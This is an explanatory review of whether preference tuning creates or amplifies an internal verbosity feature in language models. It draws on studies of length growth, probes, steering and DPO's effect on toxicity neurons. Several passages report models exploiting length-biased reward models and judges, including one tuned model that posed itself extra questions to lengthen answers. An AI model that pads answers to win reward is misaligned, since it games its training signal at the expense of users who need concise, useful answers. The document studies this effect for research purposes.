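# Does preference tuning create a verbosity feature or amplify one the pretrained model already has?

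## Longer answers after preference tuning, and four ways a model could change to produce them

Large language models tuned on human preferences tend to write longer answers than the models they started from. The usual explanation is that people, and the automated judges that often stand in for them, tend to prefer the longer of two answers, and training on their choices teaches the model to write longer ones. This explains why tuning favours length, but not what changes inside the network. Tuning might build a new internal feature that keeps answers going. It might strengthen something the model had already learned from ordinary text, which varies widely in length. Or it might make many small changes to the model's habits that together lengthen its answers, though none is specific to length.

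There is little direct evidence. Nobody appears to have studied verbosity by comparing one model's internals before instruction tuning, after it, and after preference tuning. Much of what researchers know about how tuning changes a model's internals comes from studying other traits, such as refusal and truthfulness, and may not apply to verbosity.

### How a base model becomes a chat model

Developers build a chat assistant in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. It will answer a question if the text so far looks like a document where answers follow questions, but it doesn't consistently act as an assistant. Developers then use instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on next-token prediction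 again, using example prompts paired with good answers. Preference tuning follows, and trains the model using judgements about which of two answers is better. A released chat model has normally gone through both kinds of tuning.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) catalogues dozens of preference-tuning methods. Most of the evidence on length comes from two of them.

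The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect pairs of answers, record which one people preferred, and train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty on the KL divergence discourages the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. The KL divergence measures how much the tuned model's probabilities for the same text differ from the original model's.

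Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the fresh answers, and trains the language model on the stored pairs directly. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, write its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

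Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the other one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss compares how much likelier each answer has become since training began. It falls as the increase for the preferred answer grows relative to the increase for the other, and $\beta$ sets how large that difference must be to make the loss small.

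At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the other by 5, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The lead is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the loss drops to about 0.31. Although no term in the formula refers to length, length affects training through the choice of pairs, and also because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer has more terms that can change.

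Real pipelines are more complicated than this sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly released family of models, describes a chat model trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The SFT stage started from a model that had already learned to reason at length. A claim that tuning made answers longer therefore needs to specify which earlier model is used for comparison.

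### How much longer the answers get

Early RLHF papers reported that answers grew longer and mostly attributed this to a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used PPO to tune 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets, and compared each result with the instruction-tuned model it came from. The mean answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, a set of open-ended questions with human judgements; from 203 to 257 on technical questions from StackExchange, where upvotes served as the judgement; and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues.

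They then estimated how much of the improvement in reward came from something other than length. They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin, where length is nearly constant. The rise within bins was 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on the dialogues, and 53% on StackExchange, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

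Singhal and colleagues next replaced the learned reward model with a formula based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting model to its starting point 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary PPO, and the two methods were similarly close on the other datasets. Yet the WebGPT model trained on length alone averaged only 118 tokens, about half the length of the ordinary PPO model's answers. Picking the longest of eight samples from the untouched model gave 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. So the reward for length changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented easy ways of filling space, such as repetition, so the model lengthened its answers with more descriptive writing. They acknowledge that the simulated judges may favour long answers, but that would not explain why the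 model with shorter answers won more often.

The early measurements for DPO come from Park and colleagues, who trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers in their data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, with means of 79.6 against 75.7 for the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. Without any correction for length, DPO produced answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data. Answers were longer at smaller values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from its starting point. The model learned the preference for longer answers and extended it well past the few per cent that copying the preferred answers would have added. This is roughly what one would expect if training could keep increasing some internal quantity, though the lengths alone can't establish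 that such a quantity exists.

The effect also appears in newer models. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) built a model for a company's internal requests and tested their recipe on Qwen3-8B, which had already been tuned. On a Russian version of the Arena-Hard benchmark, its answers averaged 1,116 tokens before their training, 1,388 after SFT and 2,064 after DPO. They describe the DPO step as nearly doubling the length, but that is the combined increase from both steps. DPO alone increased it by a factor of about 1.5, and SFT accounts for a good part of the total increase. On the company's own requests, the average rose from 221 to 308 after SFT and 384 after DPO.

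They also tried reinforcement learning against a reward model with no control on length, and the model began to pose itself extra questions and answer those too. With a length penalty and a stronger KL penalty, the answers came down to 1,220 tokens, about 840 fewer than the DPO model's, and scored slightly better on that benchmark, 86.0 against 85.1.

Reward models and preference data explain much of this. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a curve of reward against answer length. Reward rose steeply with length among short answers, then flattened among long ones and sometimes fell slightly. In the unfiltered data behind *Olmo 3*, the preferred answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of pairs. The developers attribute this to automated judges that favor long answers and to their own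 practice of pairing a large model's answer with a small model's, since large models produce longer answers. They capped the gap at 100 tokens for the chat data, and the tuned model's answers became substantially shorter.

Preference tuning should therefore shorten answers when the preference data favor shorter ones, and sometimes it does. In the experiments of *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the preferred answers followed a short template, and ordinary DPO reduced the model's output to about 15 words. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports a comparison on Arena-Hard in which DPO shortened an instruction-tuned model's answers from 1,254 tokens to 921 while its win rate rose from 10% to 39%. A second model, which was more polished before DPO, went from 580 tokens to 533. Preference tuning often lengthens answers, but any account of what changes inside the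 model also has to explain how it can shorten them.

### Length and verbosity

Verbosity is length, counted in tokens, beyond what the content needs. A two-page proof may contain no spare words, while the short answer "The capital of France is Paris, a city known for its rich history" is verbose.

Measuring verbosity requires some idea of how long an answer should be. For *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, and for each one the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond that minimum. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5-turbo replied "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 added its diameter, its mass and, in one case, its storms. GPT-3.5-turbo was the least verbose of the 76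 models tested, with a typical excess of 23 characters. Scores rose only weakly with release date (correlation 0.21). *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) uses ordinary question-answering datasets and divides the length of a model's answer by the length of the target answer. GPT-3 models mostly stayed within three times the target length, while Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 models often exceeded ten times.

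Models also write long answers to harder questions, though there the extra length is harder to judge. The expert answers in *Legal Research Bench* (2026) average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Most of the surplus was section headings, background that the question had not asked for, and discussion of every element of a statute, whether or not anyone disputed it. Models that wrote more also tended to score higher, but GPT-5.5 came second in accuracy with about 990 words, so the correlation probably arises more because capable models write longer answers than because length improves accuracy.

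These figures all compare finished chat models, and none isolates preference tuning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found in mid-2025 that answers to benchmark questions were getting longer over time, but that trend doesn't isolate preference tuning either. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites the group's estimate that length grew by a factor of 2.2 a year for models that answer directly and 5 a year for reasoning models, which write out their working first. Much of that working is there because it helps. When the *Olmo 3* developers cut length at the DPO stage, scores on mathematics benchmarks fell, which suggests that some of what they removed was useful.

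This distinction matters when researchers look inside a model. If they find an internal difference between long and short answers, it may reflect verbosity, or it may equally reflect that the long answers went with hard questions. Long outputs also come in kinds that have little in common, so there is no reason to assume in advance that one mechanism produces them all. The legal answers were long because of headings and background, while the Qwen model rewarded without length control kept inventing questions. Some of the longest outputs in *Style-Debiased DPO* repeated one or two sentences until the model hit its limit, which is better described as a failure to stop than as a tendency to give detail.

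### What there is to measure inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers called activations for each token, often several thousand of them. The running list that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the list into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary includes a special token that ends the answer when the model produces it.

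A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. Many properties of text seem to vary along directions. If one direction tracks whether the text is in French, the activation vector points further along it in French passages than in English ones. We measure how far by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and we call the result the activation of that direction at that token. A feature here means a property that the model represents, consisting of a direction and the inputs that activate it.

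Researchers find directions in several ways, the simplest of which is a linear probe. They collect activations from texts with known labels, such as the eventual length of the answer, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. A probe that works shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output by adding some multiple of it to the residual stream while the model is writing. If adding a supposed length direction makes answers longer and subtracting it makes them shorter, the direction has a causal effect on length. Strong steering can also break the model, which may then ramble or stop abruptly, so a careful experiment checks that the text still makes sense.

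Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder does not need someone to choose the property first. It is a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of vectors, called latents, and rewrites each activation as a sum of just a few of them. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a latent and try to work out what it represents. Some latents match an intelligible feature well, but others split one feature in two or blend several, so a latent is only a candidate for a feature. A variant called a crosscoder learns one dictionary shared by two models, which makes it an obvious tool for comparing a model before and after tuning.

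### Four changes and one outcome

Suppose a base model has a direction for length, and that later layers respond to it by making the end-of-answer token less likely. Tuning could then lengthen answers in four ways.

*Amplification* means that the existing direction becomes more active on the same inputs. A *changed trigger* means that the direction becomes active on inputs that did not activate it before. For instance, the base model might activate it when continuing an encyclopedia article, while the tuned model also activates it on a casual question. A *stronger read-out* means that later layers respond more strongly to the same activation. A *new feature* is a direction that represents the property after tuning but did not in the base model.

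To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose each unit of activation along the length direction lowers the end-of-answer logit by 0.35. On a typical prompt the activation is 2, so the direction lowers the logit by 0.7.

| Change | Activation, before and after | Logit reduction per unit | Total reduction, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 2, then 4 | 0.35 | 0.7, then 1.4 |
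| Changed trigger (on a prompt where the direction was silent) | 0, then 2 | 0.35 | 0, then 0.7 |
| Stronger read-out | 2, unchanged | 0.35, then 0.70 | 0.7, then 1.4 |
| New feature | 2 on the old direction; 0, then 2 on a new one | 0.35 for each | 0.7, then 1.4 |

Every row ends with the logit 0.7 lower. Because probabilities depend on the exponentials of the logits, this drop multiplies the odds of stopping by $e^{-0.7}$, or about 0.497. A model with a 1 in 200 chance of ending its answer at each token writes answers that average 200 tokens. Any of the four changes lowers that chance to about 1 in 402 and raises the average length to about 402 tokens.

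The constant chance of stopping is a simplification. Real models almost never stop mid-sentence and are quite likely to stop at the end of a paragraph. If the chance of stopping is 30% at each paragraph break and zero elsewhere, the same drop of 0.7 takes it to about 17.5%, and the average answer grows from 3.3 paragraphs to 5.7, a factor of 1.7 rather than the 2 given by the constant-chance model. A length direction also need not act on the end-of-answer token. It could favour words that open another paragraph, such as "Additionally", with much the same result. Neither point helps to separate the four changes, since each of them could also work by favouring such words.

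An observer who sees only the text therefore cannot tell why the model's answers have doubled in length. The effect on the logit is the activation multiplied by the read-out weight, so doubling either factor gives the same product on every prompt. If the model uses the direction for nothing else, no amount of output can distinguish amplification from a stronger read-out. Tuning can also change both factors. For example, an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.467 also give 1.4.

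Outputs alone can't identify a changed trigger, although it leaves a more distinctive pattern by lengthening only some answers. Recognising that pattern requires knowing which prompts left the direction inactive in the base model, and only the activations show that. A new feature could also switch on for exactly the same prompts.

Researchers with access to the internals can, in principle, distinguish the four changes. They can give both models the same text, so that differences in the models' own writing don't affect the comparison, and measure the activation along the old direction. A rise where the activation was already present is amplification, while activation where there was none before is a changed trigger. If the activation hasn't changed, they can push both models along the direction by the same amount; a larger response in the tuned model indicates a stronger read-out. If neither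 the activation nor the response has changed and answers are still longer, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in a direction that only the tuned model uses.

A comparison has to measure the activation along the length direction relative to the size of the whole vector, because transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. If tuning had doubled every activation, the doubling along the length direction would mean very little.

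### Where the categories blur

The definition of a new feature depends on whether a direction carried the property before tuning, which allows only a yes or no answer. Suppose tuning partly rotates an existing length direction, so that the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions is 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in size, so 0.7 is too large to be chance. The new direction clearly derives from the old one but is about 46 degrees away from it, so neither answer fits well.

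Suppose the base model had an activation of 2 along the original direction, and the tuned model reaches 4 along the rotated one. A researcher who keeps measuring along the original direction finds 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 and reports mild amplification. A researcher who finds the rotated direction afresh in the tuned model, and notices how far it is from anything in the base model, may well report a new feature. Both measurements are correct, and checking whether the rotated direction carried length in the base model doesn't show which report is right. It carried a little, with an activation of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, simply because it overlaps with the original direction.

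It is probably better to ask how much of the lengthening depends on the old direction than to ask a yes-or-no question. One could remove the old direction from the tuned model's activations and measure how much of the extra length remains. If almost none remains, it would be unreasonable to call the rotated direction new, however far it has rotated. If most of the extra length remains, the part that tuning added is producing it.

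Rarity can make an existing direction look new. Pretraining text no doubt includes a few exchanges in which a patient expert answers a one-line question at great length. Suppose a base model has a direction for this that is active on one document in a million, and after tuning it is active on every chat prompt. By the definitions above, this is a changed trigger, because the direction already existed and tuning widened its use. But a researcher who searches 100,000 documents for it in the base model has about a 90% chance of finding no instance. A sparse autoencoder would probably miss it too, because a dictionary of limited size gains almost nothing from an entry for something so uncommon. A researcher who found no trace of the direction by either method would class it as new.

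Whether a direction is rare or absent in the base model matters if the question is what preference tuning can create, though someone who only wants to control a chat model's length may reasonably treat a direction active once in a million documents as new. Tuning could make a rare direction active more often through a small adjustment to the conditions that activate it. To build a new one, some layers would have to learn to write it and later layers would have to learn to respond to it. An experiment to distinguish these cases would need to run the base model on text chosen to activate the direction, such as long assistant-style answers, because a random sample might not contain any.

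### Three positions

According to the amplification view, preference tuning only has to strengthen a representation that the base model already has. The base model has seen answers of every length and must represent something about length to predict them well. The name "amplification" is loose, because the view also includes a changed trigger and a stronger read-out, both of which reuse a direction that the base model had.

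One argument that tuning creates a new feature is that a base model continues documents of all kinds and has no fixed role as an assistant, so it may have no feature for an assistant's habit of adding more than the question needs. Tuning would then have to build one, and comparing the two models should reveal a direction that affects length in the tuned model and has no counterpart in the base model.

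The remaining possibility is that no dedicated verbosity feature exists. Instead, tuning makes a model more likely to add a heading, restate the question, mention an exception or offer a second example. Each habit has its own cause inside the network, and together they make the answer longer. A probe could still predict the length of such a model's answers quite accurately by adding up the signs of the separate habits, even though nothing in the model specifically represents length.

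## The case for amplification: models already represent length

The amplification view starts from pretraining, in which developers normally mark the end of each document with a special token that the model has to predict like any other. Suppose documents average 1,000 tokens, and a model gives the end token a probability of 1 in 1,000 at every position. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On an average document, this model's loss is about 6.9 at the end token, plus about 1 in total from giving some probability to an ending at earlier positions. A model that can tell a closing paragraph from an opening one can avoid much of this loss. The reduction is small, at most about 0.4% of the document's total loss if the loss on ordinary tokens averages around 2, but it is available on every document.

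A model could predict the end of a text by recognising sign-offs and concluding sentences, without knowing in advance how long the text will be. But advance knowledge of length helps it predict other tokens. Encyclopedia articles and forum replies open differently, for example, and a model that can distinguish them from the first sentence effectively has an estimate of length. So a base model should have some length signal, though perhaps not one separate from genre.

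*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) tests the link between predicting endings and tracking length by comparing networks trained with and without an end token. The networks learn an artificial language in which a sequence may stop only when a stack of open items is empty. In the networks that had to predict the end, the hidden states formed long clusters ordered by position in the sequence. The other networks showed no such clusters on sequences like those in training, and only some on longer ones. The paper hypothesizes that a network has to track length to predict the end token confidently. The setting is a toy one, but it isolates the effect of the end token, which can't be done with released language models.

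On this view, tuning reuses an existing length signal because gradient descent can strengthen it faster than it can build a new one. In the earlier worked example, a length direction had an activation of 2 and lowered the end-of-answer logit by 0.35 per unit of activation. Increasing that effect by 0.1 per unit lowers the logit by a further 0.2. For a nearly inactive direction, with an activation of 0.02 and an effect of 0.0035 per unit, the same increase lowers the logit by only 0.002. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss, so at first it strengthens the read-out of the existing direction a hundred times faster. A new direction needs both an activation and a read-out, and neither has much effect until the other exists. Preference tuning also penalises drift from the starting model, which favours changes that achieve a lot with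 little movement.

This argument is about which change is easier, and it assumes that the base model already has a suitable direction. It also doesn't show that tuning would change just one direction, since small changes to thousands of weakly relevant directions could add up to the same effect.

### Reading the length of an answer before the model writes it

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough evidence that models represent the length of their own answers, in *How Much is Left?*. They had three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Mistral families, answer prompts from seven datasets, and recorded the residual stream at every layer. They then fitted two linear probes. The first uses the state at the last prompt token, before the model has written anything, to predict the total length of the answer. The second uses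 the state at each token of the answer to predict how many tokens remain.

Two of the datasets ask the model to count up to a number or down from it, so the prompt fixes the length. The other five contain ordinary questions: school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), long reasoning problems (OpenThoughts) and trivia (TriviaQA). On these five, the first probe's error was between 0.57 and 0.88 times that of the best constant guess, which is the dataset's median length. For Llama on GSM8K, the probe's error was 42 tokens and the constant guess's was 59.

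Some of the probe's error is unavoidable because the same prompt produces answers of different lengths on different runs. Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten answers to each GSM8K prompt and found that an answer's length typically differed from the median of the others by about 35 tokens. No predictor that uses only the prompt can have a much smaller error. The probe closed 69% of the gap between the error of a constant guess and this limit.

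The second probe beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset tested. In 13 of them, it also beat a simple countdown from the first probe's estimate by more than a token, so the model's states carry new information about length as the answer proceeds. Probes trained on shuffled labels did little better than the constant guess. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the estimate jumped by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait" and began to reconsider, but the probe may only have learned to associate that word with many remaining tokens.

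Probes trained on ordinary questions also transferred fairly well to other datasets. They beat a constant guess fitted to the new dataset in 29 of 44 cases, whereas probes trained on the counting tasks did so in 2 of 28. A probe can evidently predict length in one setting from something that has little to do with length elsewhere, so the direction it finds is not necessarily a general "length direction".

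To test whether the direction affects the output, Merzouk and colleagues added it to Llama's residual stream at layer 24 while the model solved GSM8K problems. The mean answer was 227 tokens without steering. Within the range of steering strengths they report as well behaved, it fell to 155 at the strongest push towards "shorter" and rose to 283 at the strongest push towards "longer". The steered text was somewhat less probable under the unsteered model but did not collapse, and at most about 2% of answers hit the token limit. They did not measure whether the answers were still correct.

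Steering at other layers gave erratic results. At layer 8, a mild push towards "longer" shortened the answers from 232 tokens to 202. At layer 16, the same push made 67% of answers reach the 1,024-token limit. Layer 24 and the range were chosen after these results were seen, and random directions of the same size were not tested. The effect at layer 24 has the predicted sign, but almost any direction that affects length will shorten answers when pushed one way and lengthen them when pushed the other, so a random one would have the predicted sign half the time. The steering result is therefore weaker support than the probes.

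The probes are also limited evidence about verbosity, because hard questions tend to get long answers. A simple regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary, with no access to the model's internals, recovered about half of the first probe's advantage over the constant guess. Much of what the probe detects could therefore be the size of the task.

A more important limit for the question of what tuning changed is that a probe fitted only to the tuned model can miss amplification. If preference tuning raised the activation along the length direction by the same amount on every prompt, all answers would grow longer, but the probe's constant term would absorb the shift and the probe would predict length as well as before. Detecting amplification requires the same measurement in the model before tuning, and Merzouk and colleagues leave base models to future work.

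*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closer to a mechanism. It finds that a linear probe on the question alone can predict how many reasoning tokens a reasoning model will produce. It also identifies direction vectors whose magnitude causally affects that number, possibly by changing the logit of the token that ends the reasoning. This is close to the arrangement in the worked example. If a base model had such directions, tuning could lengthen its reasoning just by changing their magnitude. But the experiments mostly use Qwen models already trained to reason at length, and that training could have created the directions.

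### Counting the tokens already written

In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5 models to shorten sentences. They then trained a small nonlinear network to predict how many tokens of the summary the model had written so far, using outputs from various points in the model. The second layer's attention outputs worked best, usually explaining 95% or more of the variance in that count.

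A base model almost certainly represents elapsed position, the number of tokens so far, because a transformer has to track token order to process text. But elapsed position reveals little about verbosity, because a terse model and a verbose one have the same elapsed position at the fiftieth token, even if only the terse one is about to stop.

The position signal affects length. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, Moon and colleagues ranked the 5,120 individual numbers (hidden units) in the second layer's attention output by how well each one predicts position, then multiplied the most predictive ones by various factors during generation. Negative factors made summaries longer, and positive ones generally made them shorter. In one example, the model normally cut a 22-word sentence to 7 words, but it wrote 19 words when the top ten units were multiplied by −10 and 6 when they were multiplied by 10. Scaling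 the ten least predictive units changed nothing. When the prompt gave full length information, scaling the single most predictive unit was enough to change the length. A counter might well behave this way, since inflating its count would make the model finish early.

The effect has exceptions. When the prompt gave less length information, positive factors did not shorten the summaries. Scaling also had no useful effect on models with grouped-query attention, a more efficient design common in newer models, until Moon and colleagues fine-tuned them on the task.

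The study's fine-tuning results bear most directly on reuse. The table lists the three units that best predict position in Llama-2-13B-Chat before and after supervised training on summaries, with the share of variance each explains alone.

| What the prompt specifies | Top units before fine-tuning | Top units after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No length | 2,100 (0.11); 110 (0.10); 435 (0.09) | 2,741 (0.42); 1,380 (0.35); 371 (0.34) |
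| Number of tokens to delete | 2,100 (0.14); 110 (0.10); 435 (0.06) | 1,380 (0.39); 371 (0.38); 2,741 (0.37) |
| Source length, tokens to keep and tokens to delete | 371 (0.38); 2,741 (0.32); 1,380 (0.23) | 371 (0.40); 2,741 (0.39); 1,380 (0.34) |

Moon and colleagues emphasise that, with the most detailed prompt, the same three units (371, 2,741 and 1,380) rank highest before and after fine-tuning. The results for the other prompts are arguably more interesting, because before fine-tuning these units led the ranking only when the prompt spelled out the lengths, and afterwards they led it under every prompt. That looks like a changed trigger, in which training makes an existing mechanism work on inputs that did not engage it before. The match with that definition is loose, however, because the figures measure how closely each unit follows position, not how active it is. The training was also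 supervised, and it started from a chat model that had already been through RLHF. The result shows that further training can recruit units that track length, but preference tuning of a base model might have a different effect.

### One direction for concise reasoning?

Several groups have tried to shorten the chains of thought of reasoning models by steering, and one claims to have found something close to a general verbosity direction. In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) collected a long and a short solution to each of 50 mathematics problems. The model under study wrote the long solutions, and GPT-4o wrote the short ones under instructions to use mathematical notation and as little English as possible. The team fed both solutions to the model, subtracted the activation at the last token of the long solution from that of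 the short one, and averaged the differences across the problems.

Adding this vector during generation shortened a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's average solution on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 3,984 tokens to 1,543. Accuracy stayed at about 89%. A vector built from GSM8K problems had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the MATH-500 vector and shortened MATH-500 solutions nearly as much, to 1,631 tokens. Azizi and colleagues conclude that largely the same direction reduces verbosity across reasoning tasks.

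The cosine doesn't establish that the model has a direction for verbosity. Both datasets are mathematical, and in both, the long and short solutions differ in author and notation as well as length. A vector representing GPT-4o's authorship and heavy use of symbols would be similar in the two datasets even if the model had no verbosity direction. Something in the vector does shorten the working, but to show that it is verbosity, one would want long and short pairs by the same author in the same style, and a second task without mathematics, such as giving advice.

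*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) includes the random-vector control that the layer-24 experiment on Llama lacked, though it tests a different model and a different direction. The method builds a direction from points in one reasoning trace where Qwen3-1.7B was about to doubt its work, and adds it at paragraph breaks. On GSM8K, this cut tokens by 46% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Random vectors of the same size left the output unchanged or made it up to 19% longer on an easy part of GSM8K, and made it 5% to 8% longer on MATH-500. A large push in an arbitrary direction therefore doesn't explain the shortening, at least in that model.

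Other results in *VERS* fit less well with a single verbosity direction. Vitenko also built a direction the conventional way, by subtracting the average state before a "Wait" paragraph from the average state before an ordinary one. At equal strength, both directions removed roughly 90% of the paragraphs expressing self-doubt, but Vitenko's first direction shortened the median working by 55% and the conventional one by 27%. Length in that model therefore seems to depend on more than rechecking. On hard competition problems, steering with the first direction lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points at every model size tested, probably because some of the checks it removed were needed and therefore not verbosity as defined here.

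Without steering, an instruction to solve the problem concisely cut token use on GSM8K by 35% with almost no change in accuracy. So the tuned model already connects a request for brevity to shorter text. A base model may well have learned a similar connection from documents labeled as summaries or brief notes, but Vitenko steered only tuned models.

### Base models

The amplification view requires that models represent length before any tuning, and there is some evidence that they do, though not much. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and on the instruction-following version of each. The probes use the model's state at the end of the prompt to predict properties of its answer, including length. To get answers from the base models, they put example questions and answers before each prompt,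 with a written marker at the end of each answer.

The probes' predictions correlated with the actual lengths in both base and tuned models. The correlation was strong in the tuned models, where predictions were close to the true values, and weaker but still positive in the base models. Probes trained on one set of prompts also predicted length on another, though less accurately. The researchers conclude that models develop plans for content during pretraining, such as which animal will appear in a story, while structural properties such as length need reinforcement through fine-tuning.

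That conclusion is close to what amplification predicts, which is that a signal exists before tuning and becomes clearer afterwards. But a probe can be more accurate without the direction being more active. Each probe predicts the answers of its own model, and a base model's answers may be harder to predict. The examples in the prompt give it a typical length to imitate, and it may drift off the subject in ways that no internal signal predicts. Its probe could therefore show weaker correlations even if both models represented length equally well. The probes were also small nonlinear networks, so their accuracy doesn't show that the base model represents length along a direction. Dong and colleagues did not test whether the signal influences generation.

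A different kind of experiment tests how much of a chat model's behaviour one can get from a base model without changing its weights. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt with Qwen3-4B-Base. The author froze the model and trained only a set of vectors, one or three per layer, which the model adds to its activations at every token. The smaller set contains about 92,000 numbers, while the model has 4 billion parameters. The training data were ordinary instruction-tuning examples.

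With the vectors in place, the model answered questions and called itself an AI assistant. On a simple test of 25 tasks, judged by another language model, it came close to the official tuned version. It often ended its turns with the proper token, and did so far more often than the base model alone. Failing to end them was still its main weakness, especially in long conversations.

The vectors are the same for every prompt, so they carry no information about whether an answer is complete. That information must come from the frozen weights, which means the base model already contained most of what it takes to stop in a sensible place. Scaling the vectors changed how readily the model stopped. Reversing them sharply reduced the number of proper endings, and multiplying them by more than about four made the model end its turn at once.

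This supports the idea that a small change can make a real base model use its existing machinery for stopping, but the result doesn't extend to verbosity. The author imitated instruction tuning rather than preference tuning and did not measure answer length. Memory limits also restricted training to sequences of at most 256 tokens, so the vectors can have learned little about how lengthy answers end. The effective vectors were much smaller than the activations in either the base or the official tuned model, which the author takes as a sign that real tuning works quite differently. Even if the base model has a clear length signal, tuning could add another, and crosscoder studies do report length latents that appear only in the chat model.

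### What DPO did to toxicity

None of these studies compares one model before and after preference tuning. The best available precedent is research on toxicity, which does make that comparison. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO directly to GPT-2 medium, a small base model, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The model's toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

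They looked for the change in the model's MLP blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Each neuron in these blocks has a key vector, which determines the states that activate it, and a value vector, which it adds to the residual stream when active. In the model before DPO, they had found value vectors that promote insults and obscenities. DPO left those vectors, and nearly everything else in the model, practically unchanged. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original.

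The toxic neurons had become less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers combined to move the residual stream away from the states that match their keys. Lee and colleagues then multiplied just seven of the toxic keys by ten, which made those neurons easier to activate, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. DPO had left the old features in place and reduced how often and how strongly they activate, which is the same kind of change as amplification but in the opposite direction.

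Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) considerably revised the details in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three larger base models. They took each model before DPO, set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their values after DPO, and measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity this reproduced. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

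The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons shifted to reduce activation along the model's toxicity direction, and the others shifted to increase it, leaving a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied over the shifts of all the neurons that reduced this activation, they got most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma, and more than the full effect in GPT-2 and Mistral.

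The value vectors survived in every model. DPO is better described as moving the model along a direction that pretraining had produced, through slight changes to a huge number of neurons. The claim that it switched off the toxic neurons is mostly wrong. DPO therefore reused an existing direction, although the change was spread across neurons rather than located in particular ones. Yang and colleagues chose which neurons to copy using a probe for general toxicity, and those neurons may also have carried changes along other directions, including new ones.

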